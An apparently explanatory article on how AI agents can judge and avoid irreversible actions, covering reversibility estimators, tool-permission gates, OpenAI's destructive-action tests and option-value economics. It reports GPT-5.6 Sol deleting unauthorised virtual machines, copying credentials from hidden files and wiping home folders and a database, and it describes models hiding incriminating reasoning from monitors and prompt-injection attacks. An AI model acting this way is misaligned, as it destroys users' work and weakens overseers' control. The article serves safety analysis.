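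Starting with a high λ only delays the problem. Suppose λ starts at 4 in the booking example and the refundable ticket never causes a loss. Every safe step lowers λ by 0.025, so after about 150 steps it drops below 0.2 and the agent goes back to buying non-refundable tickets until one of them goes wrong. Setting α to 0 stops the decline, but if λ starts at 0, the guarantee still allows up to nine complete failures. Starting at λ̄ with α at 0 rules out failures, but the agent then never does anything except the default. A lower starting value is enough if every harmful action scores clearly differently from the default, but the designer must know that before the agent takes its first irreversible action.

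## How an agent can tell what can be undone

An impact penalty works only as well as the agent's predictions about which actions close off options. In a gridworld, the agent can get these predictions from a complete model or from thousands of practice runs. An agent that books flights and sends emails has no model of the airline's systems, and it can't safely practise on a real inbox. Researchers have tried letting agents learn from experience anyway, having them look for a way to undo an action before taking it, and listing in advance which actions can be undone.

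### Learning from experience

A robot that practises a task has to get back to its starting position after each attempt, and often a person has to put it there. To save that labour, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return to the start. Training the reset policy produces a Q-value for getting back, *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*), and the forward policy may take an action only if

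*Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) > *q*

where *q* is a threshold that the designer picks. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, *Q*ᵣ is the probability that it will succeed. When an action falls below the threshold, the reset policy takes over before the action happens. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass, so the agent can explore further from the start.

In a gridworld with squares the agent could not leave, raising *q* from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation of a robot arm pushing a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. A simulated cheetah running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

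The Q-values are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where the agent most needs them, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several copies of the network, each from a different random start. The agent could stop when any copy gave a value below *q*, when the average was below *q*, or only when every copy's value was. In the gridworld, the two more cautious rules kept the agent from exploring at all if *q* was high. In the robot simulations, the choice of rule made little difference.

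With this method, an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or one like it, and needed rescuing. This matters a great deal for agents with real tools. A booking agent, for example, would have to tell a host about a competitor before it could learn not to. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

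Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility without learning how to reverse anything. They took pairs of observations from an agent's history, shuffled each pair, and trained a neural network to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably irreversible. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The whole glass always comes before the broken one. A rubber ball bounces back up, so "ball on the table" comes after "ball on the floor" about as often as before it.

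Suppose action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′. Let *p* be the probability that *s* comes after *s*′ when both appear in the agent's history, and let φ be the probability that the agent, behaving as it usually does, ever returns to *s*. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

*p* ≥ φ/2

A *p* of 0.05 means the agent returns at most 10% of the time. This limit is twice *p* because even a fully reversible change gives a *p* of only about 0.5.

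However, an agent may never undo an action even though it could. If a booking agent always reads the calendar before it searches for flights, their order is perfectly predictable, although neither changes anything. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on the agent behaving somewhat randomly. If it takes every available action with probability at least ρ, and *a* can be undone in *K* steps, then *p* is at least (ρ^*K*)/2. This guarantee is weak when undoing takes several steps. With ρ = 0.05 and *K* = 3, a reversible action could have a *p* as low as 0.00006.

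An agent can use the estimate in two ways. It can reject any action that scores too low and choose again, or it can accept the action and incur a penalty. Rejection worked well when the task never required an irreversible step. In one test, an agent could reach its goal by a stone path or by a shorter route over grass. Walking on the grass spoiled it permanently. With rejection, the agent spoiled no grass even while it was learning, though it learned more slowly. But the classifier had already been trained on records of an agent moving at random, which had presumably spoiled a lot of grass. In a pole-balancing task, an agent that chose moves at random but rejected those scoring below 0.4 kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

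The penalty suits tasks like Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible but that about half the levels need at least one. An agent that always rejected them could not finish those levels. With the penalty, an agent solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. Reversibility was also hard to judge by eye. For example, the agent could undo one final-looking push against a wall in 17 moves.

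Later work reused these ideas for learning agents. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier that estimates whether the agent is already in an irreversible state, to help decide when to ask a person for help. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object that order prediction picks up the habits of a particular agent, looks only a fixed distance ahead, applies one threshold everywhere, and never undoes anything. They replace the classifier with a check, after each action, of whether the agent returns to the earlier state within *K* steps. A running average of the results estimates how reversible the action is. They also add a rollback, which returns the agent to its earlier state if an action turns out much worse than expected.

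In a small grid with a cliff along one side, this system reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Sorstkins and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found that the rollback mattered most. The rollback works there because the simulator can reset the agent to its previous square. The result shows how useful a general undo would be, but it is little help to an agent that has just sent an email, which can't be reset this way.

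### Searching for a way back

Two systems from late 2026 avoid having to learn from mistakes by having people write down what they already know about each tool. One is POLAR, published in October by Kang and colleagues. For every tool that changes something, a curator records how its effects could be undone and gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how confident she is.

| What the curator records | Score |
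|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | *w* |
| The action can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool makes up for the action at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

When the agent proposes one or more tool calls, POLAR reads the current state of the database and looks up a step to undo each call, working from last to first. It scores this sequence of undoing steps by its lowest-scoring step. If that score is below 0.80, or if any call has no undoing step, POLAR blocks the calls and sends a refusal. POLAR decides without using a language model, and the curator can trace every refusal to a particular record.

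The €240 ticket to Lisbon has a €20 cancellation fee, so the curator might set the loss at one-twelfth. If her confidence is 0.95, the booking scores 0.95 × 11/12, or about 0.87, and POLAR allows it. With a €60 fee and a loss of a quarter, the booking would score 0.71 and POLAR would block it. If the agent proposes the booking and the email to the host together, the email brings the score of the whole sequence down to 0. The curator sets losses in advance for whole categories, such as "cancellation fee", so cheap and expensive cancellations get the same score unless she puts them in separate categories.

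Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flights, return goods or fix their phone service. They used six small and mid-sized models and made 150 attempts for each combination of model, domain and safety method. The table gives average task scores, out of 1, without and with POLAR.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
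| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

POLAR raised the score in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of those were the weaker models on airline tasks, which gained 0.11 to 0.18. It lowered the scores of the two strongest airline agents, and in retail it cut the score of gpt-oss 120B by more than half. The retail score fell because POLAR blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, though customers often want both. The curator had recorded both actions as having outside effects.

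The airline gains are weaker evidence for searching than they look. No airline tool exactly reverses another, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation. Kang and colleagues ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals, so it blocked nearly every change the agent proposed. This version raised Qwen3 8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search in the same set of tests. Weak models may make so many bad changes that almost any way of stopping them helps. Kang and colleagues also left crashed runs out of the averages. When they compared only attempts that finished both with and without POLAR, the gain for Gemini Flash-Lite fell from 0.11 to 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

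POLAR blocked 1,745 decisions, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents it prevented is unknown. It also never carries out the undoing steps, so steps that look sound may fail in use. A gap in the records can be worse than an error in a score. If the curator notes that a cancellation makes up for a booking but leaves out that the booking system notifies the host, POLAR will approve the booking.

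A small change in the threshold the curator sets for acceptable loss can also halve what the agent is allowed to do. In a separate run, Kang and colleagues logged the airline decisions for which POLAR had found candidate routes back. All of them had a route scoring at least 0.50, but only 37% had one scoring at least 0.80, and 18% had one scoring at least 0.85.

### Declaring it in advance

In Waghmare and Sufi's system, published in November 2026, each tool has a declared class from R0 to R4. A separate program looks up the class before each call, so the system doesn't need the search, and the check doesn't depend on whether the model acts on what it recognises. The table applies the classes to the Lisbon trip.

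| Class | Meaning | Example from the trip | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the user's calendar | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put the exact earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Moving the itineraries into the archive | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step makes up for the action at a limited cost | Booking the flight with the €20 fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
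| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Emptying the recycle bin, so that only an administrator can restore the itineraries | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action reveals information or causes a loss that nobody can repair | Emailing the host | Never act without explicit approval |

R3 is the main addition to the division of actions into restorable, compensable and irreversible. It also covers changes to passwords and access rights, even when they are technically easy to reverse. An unknown tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it.

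Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a catalogue of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the 203 that have an effect, only 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. If these draft classifications are roughly right, most tools that do more than look things up can do something irreversible.

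MCP already lets developers attach hints to a tool that indicate whether it only reads, can destroy something, or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and could compare them with the draft classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the hints giving the higher class for 85 and the lower class for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because no combination of hints means "compensable" (R2), so all 13 comparable R2 tools differed. For 61 tools, the disagreement changed whether the agent would have to ask for approval. For 20 of those, the agent could have gone ahead under the hints but needed approval under the draft class. These 20 include ten tools that were read-only according to the hints and irreversible according to the draft.

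It is unclear which label is right in these cases, because Sufi often disagreed with the draft classes when reviewing a sample of 150 tools. Of the 148 tools Sufi rated, 75 matched the draft, 67 were rated higher and 6 were rated lower. The review was not independent, since Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions.

Most disagreements were in the middle of the scale. For tools drafted as R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched. For R1, R2 and R3, only 17 of 80 did, and one of the 31 tools drafted as restorable kept that class. The two sets of labels often rested on different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. This is a serious weakness because the middle classes are what the scheme adds to a simple division between safe and dangerous tools.

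Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the classes would reduce interruptions. In recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, they counted how often different rules would have paused the agent for approval. Their gate paused for anything in R2 or above. Once the agent had read data, the gate also moved to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. They compared it with a plain rule that paused for every action that changes something.

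Across 1,209 harmless runs, the class-based gate would have made the agent ask 1,904 times and the plain rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run in both cases. The finer classes therefore did not reduce interruptions. The counts were the same under both rules in every customer-service, banking and travel run. The gate led to 13 more questions in tasks on the messaging service Slack and 4 fewer in office tasks.

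The draft catalogue may explain this, because 172 of the 203 tools that have an effect are in R2 or above. A gate that lets only R1 actions through without asking therefore spares the user few requests. Saving a copy of a file before changing it can move some changes down to R1, but in the replay this removed only one request from the harmless runs. An approved budget for R2 actions, such as letting the agent pay cancellation fees of up to €50 without asking, might help more, but the replay did not include one.

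The gate did better against attacks. In 29 runs, planted instructions misled the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The gate would have paused all 29, and the plain rule would have paused 18. The gate caught the other 11 only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data into the address it requests. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the gate also caught only 18. A rule that paused only for high-severity actions would have paused just 1,087 times in the harmless runs, but it caught only 9 of the 29 attacks.

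### Why a tool's name is not enough

Giving each tool one permanent label would be simpler, but it would make the email to the Lisbon host compensable whatever it revealed. *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues for permanent labels. It holds that the class "belongs to the tool, not the task", so that every agent using the tool inherits the right handling and nobody has to argue about it again for each new feature.

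Whether a tool call can be undone may depend on the arguments the agent passes. A database tool may run a harmless search or delete a table, depending on the command. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then write rules that lower the class for narrow, clearly described uses. The rules have to be specific. For example, they can't treat every database command that begins with SELECT as read-only, because such a command can call a function that changes data. All 738 of their checks on these rules gave the expected class, but the expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules without testing whether the rules are right.

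The same tool call with the same arguments can be reversible in one context and not in another, as with the closed browser tabs. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests, the standard way of undoing a Git commit failed during an unfinished merge.

The third thing a name leaves out is who can see the change. Moving the itineraries into the archive is R1 if only the user's team can open the folder. If the partner company can open it too, someone there may already have read or acted on the change. Automatic notifications make the class harder to settle. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental ones, so moving a meeting keeps a low class if the agent can move it back, even if the calendar immediately emails everyone invited. A reviewer who counts that email would choose a higher class, and both choices are defensible.

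A label on the tool is still a reasonable default if it reflects the worst the tool can do, but it stops many harmless uses. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would stop the email that tells the host about the competitor, but it would also stop one that gives only the landing time. To stop only the first, the gate would need information that the meeting was secret, which the calendar entry may not include.

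## Training and testing language-model agents to avoid destructive actions

A gate blocks an agent's actions from outside the model, and a label helps only if somebody has classified the tool. Developers can also try to train the model itself to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI has described how it does this for Codex, its agent for writing and running software.

Codex works largely through a command line, where a short command can edit one file or delete a whole disk. A user can also ask for something destructive without realising it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch", which an agent may carry out with commands that permanently erase work.

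### Rewarding an agent for keeping the user's edits

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. The agent probably treats an unexpected change as an error to undo. The gridworld agents with a starting-state baseline made a similar mistake when they stopped other people from changing anything.

To correct this, OpenAI added a simulated user to GPT-5.3-Codex's reinforcement learning. This second model made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the agent to check with the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

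Suppose the agent is renaming a function across twenty files, and the user rewrites one of those files halfway through. The agent may finish fastest by restoring its own version, which would erase the user's work. With the added reward, the agent earns more by working around the edit.

This reward is much narrower than an impact penalty such as AUP. It covers one kind of damage OpenAI had already seen, so nobody has to choose a baseline or a set of other goals. The agent may learn a more general reluctance to destroy data, but it could also learn only to leave recent edits alone, and the reward would be the same in both cases.

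### Scores on overwriting and confirmation

OpenAI built a test to check whether the training had worked, and has used versions of it on later models. Testers plant changes and data in the agent's workspace to cause trouble, then check whether this material survives. A second score counts only the attempts in which the agent also completed the task correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

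| Model | Kept the planted changes | Kept them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol as still strong at avoiding overwrites, with a score slightly below GPT-5.5's. But Sol destroyed something it should have kept in 17% of attempts, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about two-fifths. The gap in the combined score is smaller because Sol was right slightly more often when it did keep the changes. The tasks were designed to be difficult, so both models would overwrite a user's work far less often in ordinary use.

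OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions in the prompt to be careful about overwriting. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those instructions, so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 had the instructions in this comparison. If it did, they may account for part of the five-point gap between the two models.

OpenAI still relies on written rules in the prompt to govern when its models ask for confirmation. It trains the models to follow a general policy on high-risk actions and any policy that a product's developer adds. A company building a travel agent could therefore let the agent book flights up to €250 without asking but require approval for every email. OpenAI can change its own policy quickly if a problem appears, without retraining the model. The next table gives scores for agents that operate a computer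 through its screen.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The models do well on payments and important messages, which are easy to recognise as risky. The score for the general category has stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 across all seven models, and Sol still goes wrong in about one case in 14. An email to the Lisbon host about landing times could easily fall into the general category, since it doesn't look high-stakes.

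An agent can also ask for permission too often. OpenAI has a separate test environment for agents that avoid work by asking when the task is clear and no policy calls for a pause. Training that rewarded every confirmation would presumably make this behavior more common.

### The warning about GPT-5.6 Sol

The overwriting test covers only situations that OpenAI's testers thought of, so OpenAI also simulated Sol's use inside the company to look for problems they hadn't anticipated. It took records of its staff's real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same point. Another model graded the next turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Severity 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, switching off a monitoring system or uploading private data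 to an unapproved service.

The continuations could not run on live systems, so another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the original session. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. Sol would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

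Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to Sol's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to assume that "actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Prompts that stressed persistence could make the behaviour worse. OpenAI considered the absolute rates low and released the model, advising users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

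In one incident inside the company, Sol treated permission to delete some remote virtual machines as permission to delete others. A user had authorised it to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, but Sol couldn't find them in the group of machines where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. In a second incident, it searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to another machine to restart a stalled job.

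Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex for developers, reports rates from OpenAI's simulation of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5 in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Vaughan calls these rates of destructive behaviour. If they are the severity-3 rates, they also include leaks and disabled monitors, so the rates of deletions alone would be lower.

Vaughan concludes that a destructive event within a working week is statistically inevitable for a power user, whose agent may take thousands of actions a day. If each action independently carried Sol's 0.019% risk, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would have a 61% chance of at least one such event in five days, compared with 14% at GPT-5.5's rate. At 3,000 actions a day, the chance at Sol's rate would be 94%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary users. OpenAI's staff often ran Sol at its highest reasoning settings, where OpenAI suspects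 its persistence did the most harm. The simulation also graded turns rather than actions, and a turn may contain several actions or none.

### The deletions of July 2026

OpenAI dated the system card 9 July 2026. Within days, developers reported that Sol had deleted their data. Matt Shumer, the founder of the AI company OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that when Shumer asked what had happened, Sol replied that it had caused serious data loss and stopped the process, but that many files were already gone.

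Another developer, Bruno Lemos, had asked for a small set of test data to try out an application on his own machine. According to 鹭羽, Sol produced it and ran its tests, then began clearing data nobody had asked it to clear, and deleted his live database. It couldn't restore the database automatically. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier, but Shumer's files could not be recovered.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that a third developer, Joey Kudish, also described a cleanup that began after Sol had finished the task correctly. Tidying up at the end of a task is usually good practice for a programmer, but an agent has the most reason to delete things then, and a user who has seen the finished work may have stopped watching.

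On 16 July the developer Willison (2026) reposted an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI. The team had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most often happened when the user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without either the sandbox that normally confines an agent's edits to the project folder or auto review, in which a second model checks risky commands. Sol then tried to redefine $HOME and deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

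$HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, and it normally points to the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. Sol tried to make $HOME point to a temporary folder instead. Deleting $HOME afterwards would then have removed only the temporary files. But if $HOME still has its original value when the deletion runs, the same command removes the user's real home folder. A classifier that read only the text of the command could not distinguish the two cases.

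Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", which seems a fair description of the home-folder deletions. It does not obviously explain Lemos's case, because a live database is not a home folder. It also does not fit the virtual-machine case, where Sol knew that the machines it was deleting had different numbers from the ones it had been given. A stronger preference for staying within the user's instructions could prevent that error. But an agent that believes it is deleting its own temporary files has no such instruction to break. It needs a habit of checking what a name refers to before it deletes.

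In another accident, the model may not have chosen to delete anything. Vaughan (2026), in *Data as Code*, describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August to audit the records of earlier sessions. One record contained a copy of Codex's safety instructions, which included a destructive command, presumably as an example of what to avoid. Bash, the program that runs typed commands, interpreted the text as a command and executed it, deleting the user's home directory. A model's reluctance to delete files can't prevent a deletion caused by text that the model didn't intend to run.

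### OpenAI's fixes

Sottiaux said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", but OpenAI did not want them to happen even when a user had switched off the safeguards. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he promised a detailed post-mortem and said OpenAI would update the developer message (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request), guide more users towards safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the software around the model.

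The first software change came on 16 July. Vaughan reports that the new version of Codex recognised more ways of writing a forced deletion and gave clearer reasons when it blocked one. This kind of check compares a command with a list of known dangerous patterns, so an agent can still get past it by writing the deletion in a form the list doesn't include.

OpenAI made a more direct fix in August. Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI removed one way users could enter full access mode by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of reporting by The Decoder. Checking the target addresses the $HOME mistake itself, since the software can look up which folder $HOME refers to at that moment.

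Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary, adds that OpenAI told Codex to stop reusing system variables such as $HOME and gave the models further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. That summary is the only source for the extra training, so it is less certain than the software changes.

With the updated developer message, OpenAI partly returned to the approach it had dropped. It had trained GPT-5.6 to manage without extra cautious prompting, but a week after the release it was adding written cautions again. Nobody has published a test of whether dropping the old prompt caused the deletions. The old instructions dealt with overwriting, and an agent that followed them perfectly could still have confused two meanings of $HOME.

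The safeguards that were off in July would have prevented many of the losses. Vaughan found no report of a deletion with Codex's sandbox or approval settings on. By default, the sandbox would have blocked deletion of the home folder, which lies outside the project, but files inside the project can still be deleted. In April 2026, a user had auto review switched on while an agent rewrote a program in another language. The agent judged the rewrite complete enough to clean up and requested permission to delete the whole project, which auto review approved. The reviewing model could recognise a dangerous command, but whether this deletion was safe also depended on whether the new program was finished.

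Models other than Sol have done this too. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, reports that Codex deleted the contents of the computer's main drive when asked to remove unnecessary files from a project. Similar accidents have happened with Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which two uses of one name get mixed up. These individual reports can't establish which company's agents are safer, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble.

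### Good scores and rare failures

Sol scored 0.83 for keeping planted changes and 0.98 for confirming payments, but neither score was much help in predicting the home-folder deletions in July. The overwriting test measures whether an agent respects edits it can see. The deletions happened because an agent was wrong about which files it was deleting, and a model could make that mistake even if it scored 1.00 on the overwriting test.

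Even a test of the right behaviour would probably have been too small. If an agent does something severe in 0.019% of cases, a test with 1,000 cases has an 83% chance of finding nothing. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.019%, testers would need roughly 15,800 consecutive cases without a failure. Running that many is hard because most safety tests of agents are difficult to build and slow to run. Testers can make failures more common by choosing harder situations, as OpenAI did with its planted edits, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the failure occurs in normal use.

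The simulation came closer than the other tests because it started from real work and checked for any behaviour a user would object to. It detected the tendency to exceed instructions, and one of its categories was careless destruction of data. OpenAI therefore had the right warning, but judged the rate low enough to release the model. As with the adjustable impact penalty, an average rate doesn't distinguish permanent losses from files that a backup can restore, so the rate alone doesn't show whether that judgement was reasonable.

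### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the data used in early training to how behaviour was graded during reinforcement learning. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour.

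These results suggest an improvement, but the overview compares Astra only with Sol, which had been worse than its predecessor. If Vaughan's figures are right and the halving applies to them, Astra's rate would be about 0.01%, still roughly three times that of GPT-5.5. The difference between Astra and Sol could also easily be due to chance, because 54,000 tasks would produce only about ten flags at Sol's rate of 0.019% and five at half that rate. If "higher-severity" covers more behaviour than severity 3, the counts would be larger and the evidence of improvement stronger.

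OpenAI now also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. Such monitoring works better if the model writes down what it is about to do. Sol's written reasoning described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5's had, and a monitor that read only the reasoning became better at spotting them. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what appears there. Most of the evidence so far that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to try. Still, a monitor may get less warning of a deletion from Astra than it did from Sol, even if Astra attempts fewer deletions.

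Complaints about the GPT-6 models have continued. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, damaged systemd, the software that starts and manages a Linux server's other programs, at a cost of more than $10,000. Nobody has confirmed the account. Restarting a server is normally routine and recoverable, so a rule requiring approval only for requests that sound dangerous would have allowed this one.

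## How much weight irreversibility deserves when acting for a user

An irreversible action is sometimes the right one. A traveller who is certain to fly should usually buy the cheaper, non-refundable ticket, and an agent that refused to buy it would waste her money. The agent therefore needs a way to work out how much to pay, or how long to wait, to keep her choice open. Economists developed a method for this in the 1970s, for decisions about land.

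### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can preserve a natural area or develop it. Development is permanent, and its future costs and benefits are uncertain. If the planner will know more later, she can use that knowledge only if she preserves the area now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

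Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation. Let *B*(*d*, θ) be the later benefit, where *d* is the later choice and θ is whatever the planner does not yet know. Then

option value = E[max *B*(*d*, θ)] − max E[*B*(*d*, θ)]

where each maximum is over *d*. The first term is the expected benefit if the planner learns θ and then chooses, and the second is the benefit if she has to choose first. The difference is never negative. It is zero if she learns nothing by waiting, or if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

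A two-period model in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) gives thresholds for taking an irreversible action, which also apply to an agent deciding whether to permanently delete a team's old itineraries. Suppose deletion frees storage worth €10 this month and €40 after that. The files are worth €500 if somebody needs them and nothing otherwise, and the team will know which by the end of the month. If the agent had to make a final decision today, it should delete the files when the chance that somebody needs them is below 50/500, or 10%. If it can wait a month, it should delete them today only when that chance is below 10/(500 − 40), or about 2.2%.

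At a chance of 5%, which lies between the two thresholds, the options compare as follows.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the files today | €50 |
| Keeps them for good | €25 |
| Deletes them next month, whatever the team learns | €40 |
| Waits, then deletes them only if nobody needs them | €63 |

Deleting today is worth €25 more than never deleting, so a simple cost-benefit test favours deletion, although waiting is better still. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule, which is that the planner should act now only if that €25 exceeds the sum of two values. The first is the value of learning, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, and here it is 63 − 40 = €23. The second is the value of being able to delete later even without learning anything, which is 40 − 25 = €15. The sum is €38, which is more than €25, so the agent should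 wait. An agent that counted only the value of learning would delete the files too soon, because €25 exceeds €23.

Traeger was correcting Fisher, who had argued that quasi-option value is the same as the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). That book treats a firm's chance to invest like a financial option. Its option value is the net gain from being able to postpone, which in this example is 63 − 50 = €13.

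*Metis AI* (2026) applies this literature to AI systems and argues that optimising expected value systematically underweights option value, because it treats a decision as a one-off calculation. That is true of an agent that compares only deleting today with never deleting, but an agent that also considers waiting gets the right answer from expected value alone. Irreversibility deserves exactly as much weight as the value of the later choices it removes, so an agent that adds a further penalty for losing them counts them twice.

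### The refundable fare

Take the two Lisbon fares again, €200 without a refund and €240 with one, but suppose that cancelling is now free. If the trip falls through with probability *p*, the non-refundable fare costs €200 either way, and the refundable fare costs 240(1 − *p*) on average. The refundable fare is cheaper when

240(1 − *p*) < 200, or *p* > 1/6

The right to a refund has an option value of €240*p* and costs €40. At *p* = 0.2 it is worth €48, so the agent should buy it. Including the earlier €20 cancellation fee raises the break-even value of *p* from about 17% to 18%.

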